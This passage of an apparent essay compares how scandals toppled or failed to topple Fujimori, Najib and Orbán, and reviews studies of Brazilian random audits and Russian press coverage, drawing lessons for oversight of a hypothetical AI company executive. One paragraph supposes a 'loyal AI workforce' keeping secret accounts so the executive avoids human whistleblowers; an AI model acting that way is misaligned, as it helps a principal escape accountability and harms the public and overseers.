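Fujimori made it easier for members of his coalition to leave when he announced on 16 September that he would give up his post. They then knew that their rewards would soon stop, and he had nothing left to hold the coalition together. The directors of SK Telecom, by contrast, gave up a profitable abuse to keep their posts.

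### Najib and the money in his accounts

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 2 July 2015 that Malaysian investigators had traced nearly $700 million to what they believed were Najib's personal accounts. The investigators were looking into 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund whose advisory board Najib chaired. He denied taking any money for personal gain.

Najib moved quickly against the people who could have turned the report into a prosecution. On 28 July the government announced that it had replaced the attorney general, Abdul Gani Patail, citing his health. Najib dismissed his deputy prime minister, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had publicly called on him to explain the scandal. He also gave government jobs to four members of the parliamentary committee examining 1MDB, including its chairman, and the inquiry stalled.

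The home ministry had just imposed a three-month suspension on two newspapers published by The Edge, a business media group that had reported extensively on 1MDB. A court overturned the suspension in September, so Najib did not fully control the judiciary, but the ruling did not threaten his position.

In January 2016 the new attorney general, Mohamed Apandi Ali, cleared Najib of any crime. Apandi said that $681 million in the accounts had been a gift from the Saudi royal family and that Najib had returned $620 million of it.

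Foreign authorities still pursued the case. Swiss prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into 1MDB. Singapore jailed several bankers and shut the local branches of two Swiss banks. In July 2016 the US Justice Department went to court to seize more than $1 billion in assets, including rights to the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. It alleged that officials and their associates had taken more than $3.5 billion from the fund, and described payments to "Malaysian Official 1", who a Malaysian minister later acknowledged was Najib. Najib nevertheless remained in office, and President Trump received him at the White House in September 2017.

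Najib's party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), mostly supported him. It postponed its leadership elections until after the next general election, so unhappy members had no early chance to replace him. Evidence at his later trial showed that some of the money in his accounts had gone to UMNO. Politicians who had benefited from it would have had little reason to demand a full investigation.

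UMNO expelled Muhyiddin in 2016. He and Mahathir Mohamad, who had been prime minister from 1981 to 2003, founded a new party and allied it with the established opposition. McMillan and Zoido had listed Mahathir's Malaysia among the countries that held elections while the ruling party kept control.

In May 2018 Mahathir's alliance won 113 of the 222 seats in parliament, and the ruling coalition lost power for the first time since independence in 1957. Voters were also angry about living costs and a new consumption tax, so the scandal alone does not explain the result. The new government barred Najib from leaving the country, and prosecutors charged him in July.

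A court convicted Najib in 2020 in a case involving 42 million ringgit, roughly $10 million, from a former 1MDB subsidiary. He went to prison in August 2022 after Malaysia's highest court upheld his 12-year sentence, even though his party, UMNO, was leading the government again. The pardons board later halved the sentence. In December 2025 another judge rejected his claim of a Saudi gift, convicted him in the main 1MDB case and sentenced him to 15 more years.

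### Why Fujimori fell so much faster

| | Peru | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A film of a bribe | Bank transfers that Najib said were a gift |
| Ruling group | President and adviser turned on each other; legislators defected | Najib dismissed his main critic; most of the party stayed |
| Foreign authorities | Could withhold aid and recognition | Could seize assets and prosecute bankers |
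| Next regular election | 2005 | 2018 |

A film of a man counting out cash is much harder to dispute than a bank transfer. Kouri's explanation was absurd, but the attorney general had approved Najib's, so UMNO politicians who wanted to keep supporting Najib could cite an official finding.

But recordings do not always bring down a leader. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where in 2000 an opposition politician released tapes that a bodyguard had secretly made in President Leonid Kuchma's office. The tapes included Kuchma ordering officials to manipulate votes in the presidential election, and threats against Georgy Gongadze, a journalist whose beheaded body was found in a forest. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited until they gave up. A leader can also claim that a real recording is fake, and researchers have since run experiments to test how this tactic affects voters.

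The unity of the ruling group better explains the difference in timing. Najib removed his most prominent critic within four weeks, which showed everyone else that disloyalty would be punished. Fujimori could not do the same to Montesinos, who had evidence against him and much of the governing elite. Montesinos's secret tapes had kept people loyal, but once one leaked, anyone who had taken money in his office had reason to expect that their own tape might be next.

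Fujimori also had a smaller margin than Najib. He held 64 of 120 seats and would lose his majority if four legislators left. Najib's coalition had won 133 of 222 seats in 2013, so 22 members would have had to leave to end its majority, and each would have been unsure whether the other 21 would go through with it. Montesinos had bought a few spare votes so that no single legislator could demand concessions by threatening to leave, but those votes could not protect Fujimori's majority if several left at once.

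Najib's supporters split, but those who left could not remove him immediately. Muhyiddin lost his office before he could use it against Najib. He and Mahathir became a threat to Najib at the election, when they offered a familiar alternative to voters who had always supported UMNO.

An election was essential to Najib's fall but not to Fujimori's. Fujimori was gone before Peru held its early election, and the next regular one was not due until 2005. Before Malaysia's 2018 election, the government had redrawn constituencies in its favour and passed a law against "fake news", but opposition parties could still campaign, and officials counted enough of the votes honestly for the opposition to win. If Najib had been able to cancel or thoroughly rig that election, he might well have remained in office despite what investigators had found abroad.

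Those investigators mattered more after Najib lost power. They had preserved a detailed record of the money while Malaysian officials were closing the case, and Malaysian prosecutors could then draw on it. Similarly, a foreign regulator might keep evidence about an AI company that the company's own government preferred to ignore, but the regulator would probably have to wait for someone in that country to act.

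The chief executive in the earlier example would do better to copy Najib than Fujimori. She could dismiss the director most likely to challenge her, then appoint a new general counsel and have that person clear her. If she had a loyal AI workforce, she would also avoid one of Montesinos's main weaknesses. He dealt with more than 1,600 people and needed a bookkeeper to track the money, and the bookkeeper took the tape. An AI system could keep the same accounts with no human employee involved.

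With dual-class shares, she would also have less to fear from elections than Najib, who could influence the 2018 vote but could not be sure of winning it.

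## Hungary: a captured press and a government that fell after sixteen years

Najib lost power in an election that his government had tilted but did not control. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, had far longer to prepare for a hostile vote. His party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026) describes how Fidesz used repeated two-thirds majorities to redraw the electoral system and fill the top posts in the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media regulator. By 2026 pro-government outlets made up over 80 percent of Hungary's traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by six civil society groups. That April Orbán lost so heavily that his opponents won enough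 seats to change the constitution.

### How the government captured the press

The new government began with the regulator, passing media laws in 2010 that put the press, the national news agency and the media market under one authority and its Media Council. According to 444's *The Art of Media War* (2022), the government appointed the authority's leaders for nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms. The first president, Annamária Szalai, had belonged to Fidesz. Her successor, Mónika Karas, was a lawyer who had worked for the party since the early 1990s.

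Public television became a reliable supporter of the government. According to ODIHR's international election-observation report, *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), the government received about 43 percent of news airtime on the public channel M1 during the 2026 campaign and Fidesz another 22 percent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. The main opposition party, Tisza, received about 29 percent, most of it negative. Hungarian law required balance, but the highest fine for biased public coverage was under 2 million forints (about €5,000), and the supreme court cut it to a sixth of the original amount. When judges on that court found coverage biased, the Constitutional Court annulled their rulings. The judges then reached the same result with new reasoning, and the Constitutional Court annulled that as well.

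To control private outlets, Orbán needed friendly owners. For years the most important was Lajos Simicska, his college roommate, whose business group owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*. The group bought several billboard companies in 2009, and in 2011 Simicska's business partner bought *Metropol*, a free newspaper distributed in subway stations. Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015. Several of *Magyar Nemzet*'s leading journalists resigned on a single day, and Simicska called Orbán obscene names in interviews.

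Orbán's allies soon assembled a replacement. A government commissioner bought TV2, one of the two main commercial television channels. A firm with ties to the central bank governor's cousin bought Origo, one of the two leading news sites, and a friend of Orbán's bought several regional newspapers. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) measures the size of these holdings by their share of private companies' advertising, which leaves out state spending.

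| Market | 2006 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily newspapers | 4% | 26% | 26% |
| Billboards | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Online news | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Television | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The billboard figure fell to zero because Simicska's companies no longer counted as friendly. The new owners had no close business ties with one another, and Szeidl and Szucs compare this to divide and rule. Simicska had been able to turn a large part of the pro-government press against Orbán in one day, but after 2015 no single owner could.

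In November 2018 most of these owners, who were pro-government businessmen, donated their outlets to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA), as Szakacs and Dunai (2018) reported for Reuters. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government decree hinders antitrust inspection of giant right-wing media holding* (2018) counted 476 outlets from 15 publishers, with combined revenue of 55 billion forints, or €170 million. On 5 December the government declared by decree that the merger was of national strategic importance. The competition authority, GVH (2020), later explained that the decree left it no power to examine the deal, and a Budapest court agreed. KESMA then had 40 percent of turnover in the news segment of the market, according to CEETV.

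A foundation has no owner who can sell it or change sides, but it still needs money. Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026) reports that running the combined group cost about 50 billion forints a year and that most of the money came from state-funded advertising. Because the money went through advertising, Hungarian officials could pay by invoice, which Montesinos could not do.

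Átlátszó, an investigative non-profit, sued for the records of the prime minister's office and obtained data on nearly 400 campaigns between January 2020 and March 2024. The office had spent 188 billion forints on them, all through one agency. Telex used the data to study three loyal titles outside the foundation. One of them, the weekly *Demokrata*, had about 15,000 online readers a day, and advertising experts thought its prices were at least ten times the market price. Another, *Magyar Hírlap*, charged the government the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 people visited its site each day. Telex competes with these titles and its experts are anonymous, but the spending figures come from the government's records.

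MJRC's *From Moscow to Silicon Valley* (2026) presents Hungary as one of six models of media capture worldwide, and contrasts its "methodical consolidation playbook" with the Russian state's comprehensive restructuring of the media. In Hungary, critical outlets remained legal but had to compete with rivals that could survive without readers.

### Did the advertising change what newspapers printed?

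A government can defend such spending by saying that state companies advertised where their customers were. Szeidl and Szucs tested that defence with monthly advertising data for 1994 to 2016, covering the 500 largest private advertisers, the 200 largest state-owned ones and 470 government agencies. They used the private companies as a guide to how an ordinary advertiser would behave.

Under left-wing governments, state companies divided their advertising between *Magyar Nemzet* and its left-wing rival, *Népszabadság*, much as private companies did. Under right-wing governments, they moved 37 percentage points more of it to *Magyar Nemzet* than private companies did. When Simicska's partner bought *Metropol*, the paper's share of state companies' newspaper advertising jumped from under 20 percent to over 50 percent within about a month. Its readers cannot have changed that fast, so a wish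 to reach different customers does not explain the jump. The share of state companies' billboard advertising that went to Simicska's group also rose, from under 30 percent before the 2010 election to as much as 93 percent after it. A wish to support conservative journalism does not explain that rise, because billboards contain no journalism.

To measure what the government got in return, Szeidl and Szucs listed scandals involving alleged abuse of public resources and searched each outlet's online articles for keywords that identified them. They then compared an outlet whose ties to the government had changed with a similar one whose ties had not. For *Magyar Nemzet* after Simicska's break with Orbán, the calculation is in essence

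effect = (N₂ − N₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

N is the percentage of *Magyar Nemzet*'s articles that mentioned at least one scandal, before (1) and after (2) the break. H is the same percentage for *Magyar Hírlap*, a smaller right-wing daily that had nothing to do with Simicska. Subtracting the change in H removes the effect of there being more scandals to report. For Origo, the comparison is with Index, the other leading news site.

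| Event | State companies' advertising | Articles on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Origo's editor replaced, 2014 | Up 17 to 21 points | Down 0.5 points |
| Simicska breaks with Orbán, 2015 | His dailies' share fell from over 60% to under 20% | Up 1.25 points in *Magyar Nemzet* |
| Government ally buys Origo, 2016 | Up 49 to 61 points | Down 1.65 points |

Both Origo rows show the change from the period before the editor left. A change of about one percentage point is large here, because only 1.3 percent of *Magyar Hírlap*'s articles mentioned a scandal after the break. *Magyar Nemzet* went from covering corruption slightly less than *Magyar Hírlap* to covering it about 70 percent more.

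The *Magyar Nemzet* result does not prove that money was the reason, because Simicska was now Orbán's enemy and might have printed more about corruption even if the advertisements had kept coming. Origo's change of editor is stronger evidence, because the site still belonged to the Hungarian subsidiary of the German company Telekom, which had no obvious loyalty to Fidesz. The government may have had other ways to pressure a telecommunications company, though.

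In the version that *Econometrica* published in 2021, Szeidl and Szucs added a statistical model that uses changes in coverage under the same owner to separate owners' political beliefs from the exchange of favours. They found that both mattered. They also found that advertising can influence who owns the press, because it makes a newspaper more profitable for an investor who supports the government than for one who does not.

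The 2017 paper also estimates what the favouritism cost. If σ measures how easily an advertiser can replace one outlet with another, the share of the advertising budget that state companies wasted is approximately

L ≈ (1/2σ) Σ s*ᵢ ((sᵢ − s*ᵢ) / s*ᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the share of state companies' advertising spending that went to outlet i, and s*ᵢ is the share that private companies gave it. The waste grows with the square of the gap between the two, so large favours waste disproportionately more money than small ones. State companies wasted an average of 9 to 33 percent of their advertising budgets under right-wing governments, depending on σ. On the higher estimates of waste, moving a dollar to a friendly outlet cost the state about $1.90, which Fidesz evidently accepted in return for favourable coverage.

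### The pardon and the insider

On 2 February 2024 the independent news site 444 reported that Hungary's president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned the former deputy director of a state children's home, who had been convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse there. He had pressed children to withdraw their accusations against the director. Judit Varga, the justice minister at the time of the pardon, had countersigned it.

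Fidesz had long presented itself as the protector of children, and the state had paid for advertisements promoting its "child protection" referendum. So Fidesz voters could not easily dismiss the story as a liberal complaint. Orbán proposed a constitutional ban on pardons for crimes against children, but that did not end the protests. Novák resigned on 10 February, and Varga, who was due to lead the party's list in the European elections, gave up her seat in parliament the same day.

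Publication had ended two senior politicians' careers within nine days, in a country where the government controlled most of the press, but Orbán stayed in office. Neither a court nor parliament had forced the two women out. Hungary's president has little executive power and Varga was no longer a minister, so Orbán could lose both without losing any control. As at SK Telecom, the concession probably helped to protect the people in charge.

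Péter Magyar then turned the scandal into a challenge to Orbán himself. Magyar was Varga's former husband and had held well-paid posts at state-owned companies. He gave them up on the day of the resignations and attacked the government in a long interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views. In March he published a recording he had secretly made of Varga at home a year earlier. On it she said that aides to Antal Rogán, the minister in charge of government communications, had tried to alter documents in a corruption case. Rogán kept his post, and Varga said that Magyar had intimidated her into making the claim, which he denied.

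Magyar took over Tisza, a small and dormant party. Few people had heard of it in the winter, but at the European elections that June it won 29.6 percent of the vote. Fidesz still came first with 44.8 percent.

### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and Fidesz 38.6 percent, with a record turnout of 79.6 percent. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk won six, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Orbán conceded within hours of the polls closing.

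A two-thirds majority takes 133 seats, so Tisza had a comfortable margin. That majority mattered because Fidesz had protected many of its appointees with laws that only two-thirds of parliament could change. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) counts about 60 such laws governing the main state institutions. With only a simple majority, Magyar could have formed a government, but he would have had to work with Orbán's judges, prosecutors and regulators.

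Fidesz's own electoral system supplied much of Tisza's margin in seats. Hungary elects 106 members in single constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the rules for allocating the other seats also favour the largest party. Orbán presumably built the system this way because he expected Fidesz to keep coming first. In 2022 it gave Fidesz 135 seats with 54 percent of the vote. In 2026 Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies, as D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) records, and took six more seats overall than Fidesz had won in 2022, with a slightly smaller share of the vote.

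The votes were counted honestly even though the contest was unfair. ODIHR reported that public resources were misused and that contestants did not compete on equal terms. It also assessed voting positively in 99 percent of the 1,431 polling stations its mission observed, and faulted only three of the 122 counts.

### Why Orbán lost

The government's control of the media was about as extensive in 2022, when Fidesz won easily, as in 2026, when it lost. Something else must have changed, and the economy is the obvious candidate. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) argues that Orbán asked people to think about war and sovereignty while they worried about stagnation, inflation and falling living standards. State television can mislead people about a distant war more easily than about the price of food. Political Capital argues that the Orbán system depended on continually showing that most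 people supported it, and that economic crises made this impossible.

But the economy and corruption are hard to separate in Hungary. The European Union had frozen billions of euros in funds over the government's breaches of the rule of law, and the freeze worsened economic stagnation. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* lists corruption, the enrichment of the elite, inflation and poor public services as decisive issues for voters. Years of reporting on officials' wealth may have had little effect while living standards were rising, and then given people an explanation when living standards stopped rising.

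Discontented voters also needed a candidate they would support. In 2022 the left-wing parties united against Orbán and still lost. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, credits much of Magyar's victory to his decision to compete for the same patriotic, centre-right voters as Fidesz. He could do so because he came from Fidesz. A voter who distrusted liberal journalists might still believe a man who had belonged to the governing elite and had been married to one of its ministers. The pardon story therefore mattered more than the resignations suggest, because it gave Magyar the occasion to leave. In Malaysia, Mahathir had also benefited from being a former insider.

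Magyar also campaigned where the independent press was weakest. He spent more than a year touring villages where, according to Ésik, local radio broadcast government propaganda as news and Fidesz mayors decided who got public-works jobs. People there kept their political opinions to themselves. Ésik thinks Tisza signs in the windows of ordinary houses showed them that their neighbours were unhappy too, and that the fear then disappeared quickly. Ésik has no survey evidence for this, but Tisza nearly swept two poor north-eastern counties that had been among Orbán's safest. The visits and window signs produced the same shared knowledge that a broadcast can.

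Ésik goes too far when he says Orbán did not lose his base. He puts Fidesz's vote at 2.8 million in 2022, and Political Capital puts it at 2.4 million in 2026. So at least 400,000 voters left or stayed home, even though turnout rose by about ten percentage points.

Online media gave Magyar a national audience that KESMA could not take away. Tech Policy Press' *Old Tricks, New Tech* makes the general point that governments could capture domestic regulators and markets, but the big platforms remained beyond their immediate reach. Fidesz had previously dominated social media by buying political advertisements, but Meta stopped accepting those before the campaign. The party's politicians then posted twice as often as Tisza's, yet Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. The outlets the government had bought also had, in many cases, very few readers. The three loyal titles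 that Telex studied had at most about a quarter of the audience of the leading news sites, despite their state funding.

The dramatic scandals of the last few weeks probably mattered less than they seemed to. Shortly before the vote Bence Szabó, a former police captain, described in a 90-minute filmed interview with the investigative site Direkt36 how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza and had used an elite anti-child-pornography police unit to investigate two of the party's IT specialists on spurious grounds. On 26 March a civic group released *The Price of a Vote*, a documentary alleging intimidation and vote-buying on Fidesz's behalf in 53 constituencies, half the total. CEPS's *Orbán’s out, Magyar’s in* (2026) also mentions a film about Magyar's own campaign and leaked recordings of Orbán and his foreign minister talking to Russian officials.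 But Fidesz had been behind in the polls since the start of the year, so the late disclosures may have enlarged Tisza's majority but cannot explain why it was already winning.

One late story may have had a more direct effect. Journalist Szabolcs Panyi reported that the foreign minister had allegedly passed confidential information from EU meetings to Russia, and the authorities accused Panyi of spying. PISM thinks that Fidesz then made only limited use of Russian help in the campaign, probably because it feared further embarrassment. If so, the story restrained the government even while the authorities were prosecuting Panyi.

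A captured outlet would have been little use to any of these people. The pardon story, Magyar's first interview and Szabó's testimony all appeared in independent online media, most of it small. The television channels RTL and ATV also remained balanced. Capture probably delayed Orbán's fall, since voters who relied on local radio and M1 heard little about corruption for more than a decade, and he won three further elections in that time. But it could not secure him the 2026 election, because he still let opponents run and some outlets publish, and he accepted the count.

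His media empire weakened quickly, and by August 2026 Telex was reporting its collapse, which it attributed simply to the end of state money. The people Orbán had appointed were harder to remove. The elected members of the election commission would serve until September 2031 unless parliament changed the law. The day after the vote, Magyar was still demanding that the president and the Fidesz-linked constitutional judges resign.

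### What could serve as an election inside a company

The closest equivalent in a company is the shareholders' annual vote for directors. If all shares carry equal votes, a chief executive who has lost the confidence of most owners can lose that vote even if friendly newspapers praise her. Dual-class shares can protect her. If she owns 15 percent of the shares, and hers carry ten votes each while all others carry one, she has about 64 percent of the votes.

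Orbán's electoral rules also magnified his support, but they favored whichever party came first, and in 2026 that was Tisza. A company founder's extra votes stay with her even if a challenger becomes more popular.

Employees in most companies have no vote. They can threaten to leave, but they have to do it openly. A Hungarian villager could hide their views from the mayor and vote for Tisza in private, while an engineer who signs a letter against the chief executive can be identified and may lose unvested shares. Orbán also had to face more or less the same electorate every four years. A chief executive can replace the staff who oppose her, and she doesn't have to ask the rest for their support by any fixed date.

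An AI company can also buy influence over the press lawfully, by advertising with publishers or paying to use their articles. It would have to spend far more than Fidesz did to dominate a large country's media, and readers could still turn to outlets that refused the money. But Orbán's press depended on the state budget, which he lost control of when he lost the election. An AI company would keep its revenue after a change of government, unless the new government cancelled its contracts or restricted its business.

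National elections could therefore affect such a company indirectly, because voters who cannot dismiss its chief executive can still elect politicians who will appoint a stricter regulator or a more independent prosecutor. For that to happen, the company's conduct would have to become an election issue, and in Hungary even corruption at the top of government took years to decide an election.

An insider who breaks with an AI company also has fewer options than Magyar had. Magyar took over an existing party and used it to replace Orbán. A senior researcher who leaves an AI company can found a competitor and take colleagues and customers along, but the chief executive would keep her job and her control of the models.

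## Audits in Brazil and companies in Russia: the measured effect of publicity

Hungarians voted in April 2026 after years of corruption stories, high inflation and the arrival of a new challenger, and nobody can tell how many votes each of these changed. The causes are also hard to separate in the falls of Nixon, Fujimori and Najib. Szeidl and Szucs measured what friendly Hungarian newspapers left out, but not what would have happened to politicians if the papers had printed it. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers need many leaders in similar positions and a close to random process that determines which of them the public hears about. Brazil's government came close to running such an experiment in 2003, when it began choosing by lottery which towns to audit.

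### A lottery for auditors

Brazilian mayors spend large sums of federal money on schools, clinics and public works. The federal comptroller's office (CGU) drew the names of municipalities at random, with journalists and party representatives invited to watch, and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each place for about ten days. Prosecutors and the local legislature received the full report. The CGU put a summary online and gave it to the press, so journalists were mostly passing on evidence that the auditors had found.

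The town of São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, paid a firm R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had no construction experience and hired another company to do the work for R$1.8 million. It also gave the mayor's family an apartment worth R$600,000.

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by the economists Ferraz and Finan, studied 373 first-term mayors who could run again in Brazil's municipal elections of October 2004, which fell in the middle of the programme. The CGU audited 205 of their municipalities before the vote and 168 after it. For each report, Ferraz and Finan counted the violations that involved rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. They could then compare mayors who had the same number of violations but differed in whether voters could learn about those violations before the election. The lottery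 had set the audit dates, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike, and they were on nearly every characteristic that Ferraz and Finan checked.

### What the reports cost the mayors

On average, re-election rates were only 3.6 percentage points lower where the audit came before the vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect depended heavily on what the audit found, because most Brazilian voters already expected some corruption. A clean report therefore helped a mayor, while a report of one violation roughly matched what voters had assumed.

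Ferraz and Finan therefore let the effect vary with the number of violations, V. In their preferred estimate, an audit before the vote changed a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, by

6.8 − 7.0 × V

They made a similar calculation that also took account of local AM radio stations, which existed in 27 percent of the municipalities. Their published coefficients imply these changes:

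| Violations reported | All municipalities | No local radio | One local station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 | −3 | +24 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | +6 |
| 2 | −7 | −7 | −11 |
| 3 | −14 | −9 | −29 |

Suppose 100 first-term mayors each have three violations. If the audit reports come out after the election, about 43 of them will win a second term, the same rate as in the comparison group. If the reports come out before it, about 29 will win, so publicity removes about 14 mayors. The other 57 who leave office would have lost or not run anyway, and anyone who credited publicity with all 71 departures would overstate its effect. Famous cases of exposed leaders who fell can mislead in the same way. The 29 who win keep their jobs even though federal auditors have documented three violations by each of them.

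These estimates are less certain than the formula implies. The figure of 7.0 points per violation is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.8 points, which Ferraz and Finan could not distinguish from zero.

The radio result is stronger, since it holds with or without the outliers. Radio stations weren't assigned by lottery, though, so towns that have one may differ in other ways. The pattern remained after Ferraz and Finan controlled for literacy, income, inequality, urbanisation and political competition. Newspapers made no detectable difference, but few people in small Brazilian towns read them. Radio presenters there often took calls from listeners about bad services and corruption, so a report could become a topic of local conversation.

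Politicians spread the findings too. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger publicized the audit report in pamphlets and on a large television screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the CGU.

### Six trials that found no effect

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six randomised trials that tested whether giving voters information would by itself produce the same result. The trials were part of a project called Metaketa I and took place in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, which had two. A seventh, planned for India, never took place. In the two months before an election, the teams gave individual voters accurate information about their politicians' performance through flyers, text messages or videos. Most teams had asked the voters beforehand what they believed, so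 they knew whether the information was better or worse than each voter expected.

The teams also registered their main analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. That matters in this field because journals are more likely to publish a striking effect than a failure to find one.

Across 24,007 observations, bad news changed support for the incumbent by an estimated +0.36 percentage points and good news by +0.62. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the one for bad news has the opposite sign from what would be expected. The information did not change voters' views of the politicians' honesty or effort either. Dunning and colleagues had expected loyal partisans to resist bad news more than other voters, but they found no such difference.

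Brazilian mayors lost elections over audit reports, yet the Brazilian trial also found no effect when researchers told voters whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. Neither the country nor the kind of information can therefore explain the difference.

The way the information reached people might matter. A flyer informs one voter in private, while a radio programme reaches a whole town and lets listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too. Three of the Metaketa teams tested whether this shared knowledge matters by also giving the information in public meetings or similar settings. Dunning and colleagues report that good news had a large effect in those settings, mostly from one trial, but bad news had none. These trials therefore give some support to the idea that publicity works through shared knowledge, though not for scandals.

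The studies also measured different outcomes. The trials recorded how individuals voted, while the main Brazilian result concerns who won. Ferraz and Finan found that, among mayors who ran again, each additional violation cut the margin of victory by 3.4 points. In a two-candidate race, fewer than two voters in a hundred switching sides would produce that change. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect only shifts of about five in a hundred or more, so an effect too small for them to detect could still decide close elections.

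The most plausible reading of the two studies together is that bad news changes few votes, but changes more when a local broadcaster repeats it and an opponent campaigns on it. This is roughly what happened in Hungary after the pardon scandal. Some of the original Brazilian effect may have been chance.

### Fear of voters and fear of prosecutors

Politicians might fear exposure even if voters react weakly, provided somebody else reacts strongly. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, returned to the Brazilian programme after it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. In each lottery, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time.

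Auditors found 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in the places they had visited before. They found no such drop in ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or incomplete forms, which suggests that officials had become more wary of stealing but no better at administration. Avis and colleagues found no signs that mayors had instead learned to hide corruption better, such as a change in the type of fraud or a shift of spending to other sectors, although they could not rule this out entirely.

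A past audit also made it 20 percent more likely that the police would mount an anti-corruption operation in a municipality or that a court would convict its mayor. The base was low, so this meant about 30 more legal actions on top of roughly 140. The rise was mostly in municipalities with their own judicial district, where legal actions increased by 35 percent. A convicted mayor could not run for any office for at least five years.

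To separate the fear of voters from the fear of penalties, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a mayor's choices. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so in the model a second-term mayor has no voters to worry about. He chooses the amount of corruption, e, that maximises

e − pe(b₀ + b₁e)

The first e is what he gains. The chance of legal action against him is pe, and b₀ + b₁e is the penalty, which grows with the amount he takes. His best choice is

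e* = (1 − b₀p) / (2b₁p)

This amount falls as p rises, and p depends partly on how likely he thinks an audit is. A first-term mayor takes less, because he might also lose the election.

Avis and colleagues fitted the model to the audit data and then removed one influence at a time. They calculated that the threat of legal penalties from audits reduced corruption by 13.8 percent, mayors' fear of losing votes reduced it by 5.3 percent, and voters replacing corrupt mayors with more honest ones reduced it by less than 0.1 percent. The legal threat therefore accounted for about 72 percent of the total reduction.

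The 72 percent figure probably overstates the effect of the courts. The model counts every deterrent other than losing votes as legal, even a mayor's fear of disgrace among his friends. Simpler comparisons point the same way as the model but are imprecise. For instance, second-term mayors reduced corruption about as much as first-term mayors did, as one would expect if votes mattered little, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference.

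The model also suggests that voters played such a small part because few of them learned how much a mayor had taken. Avis and colleagues estimated that voters had only a 1.5 percent chance of finding out without an audit and about a 10 percent chance with one, whereas prosecutors received every audit report.

The press still mattered. In municipalities with local radio, corruption fell by 7.5 percent for each neighbouring municipality that the CGU had audited, while audits of neighbours had no detectable effect where there was no local media. Mayors apparently had to hear about a neighbour's audit before it deterred them. In March 2010 the police arrested the mayor of Satubinha, in the state of Maranhão, after an audit. According to a local political blog, the mayor of nearby São Bento left town in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest.

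So both competing views about exposure are partly right in Brazil. Radio spread the fear, but the fear was justified because the police and courts were acting. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, raising legal penalties by 10 percent reduced corruption by almost 10 percent. Giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits reduced it by only 1 to 2 percent, because some mayors would learn that auditors had come less often than they feared.

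### Russian companies and the foreign press

Company managers do not face voters, so evidence from business is closer to the case of an AI company. Dyck, Zingales and Natalya Volchkova studied corporate governance violations in Russia between 1999 and 2002 to see whether coverage in the foreign financial press made a company more likely to reverse a violation.

Simply comparing heavily and lightly covered abuses would exaggerate the effect of publicity, because the worst abuses attract the most articles and would also provoke the strongest resistance without any coverage. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales avoided this problem by using the portfolio of the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that deliberately sought press attention for abuses at companies whose shares it held. Two equally bad violations could therefore receive different amounts of coverage because Hermitage had invested in only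 one of the companies. This let the researchers isolate the part of the coverage that did not simply reflect how bad the abuse was.

"The Corporate Governance Role of the Media: Evidence from Russia" found that one more article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised the chance that a company would reverse a governance violation by five percentage points. That is a large effect for a single article, though additional articles cannot keep adding five points each indefinitely.

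The method assumes that Hermitage's investments affected the outcome only through the press. If the fund also put pressure on officials or went to court over the companies it owned, some of the five points are due to those efforts. The fund may also have preferred to invest where it expected to win. Foreign newspapers had no authority over Russian companies, so in every successful case a manager, an owner or an official had to decide to undo the violation. The study measured reversals like the one at SK Telecom and did not measure dismissals.

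Coverage worked only when the company had broken a norm that most of society accepted. This could matter a lot for AI companies, because people have not yet agreed on many of the relevant norms. Readers would need no explanation of why it was wrong if the chief executive in the earlier example lied to her board, but many of them might see nothing improper in her keeping the company's best model for her own use.

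The Russian study also found that coverage depends partly on lobbying by people who want a story published. Hermitage had money at stake, which gave it a reason to keep calling reporters. An AI company's investors may instead want to avoid coverage if they think a scandal would reduce the value of their shares. Former employees, rivals or campaigners would then have to make the calls.

### From a small-town mayor to an AI executive

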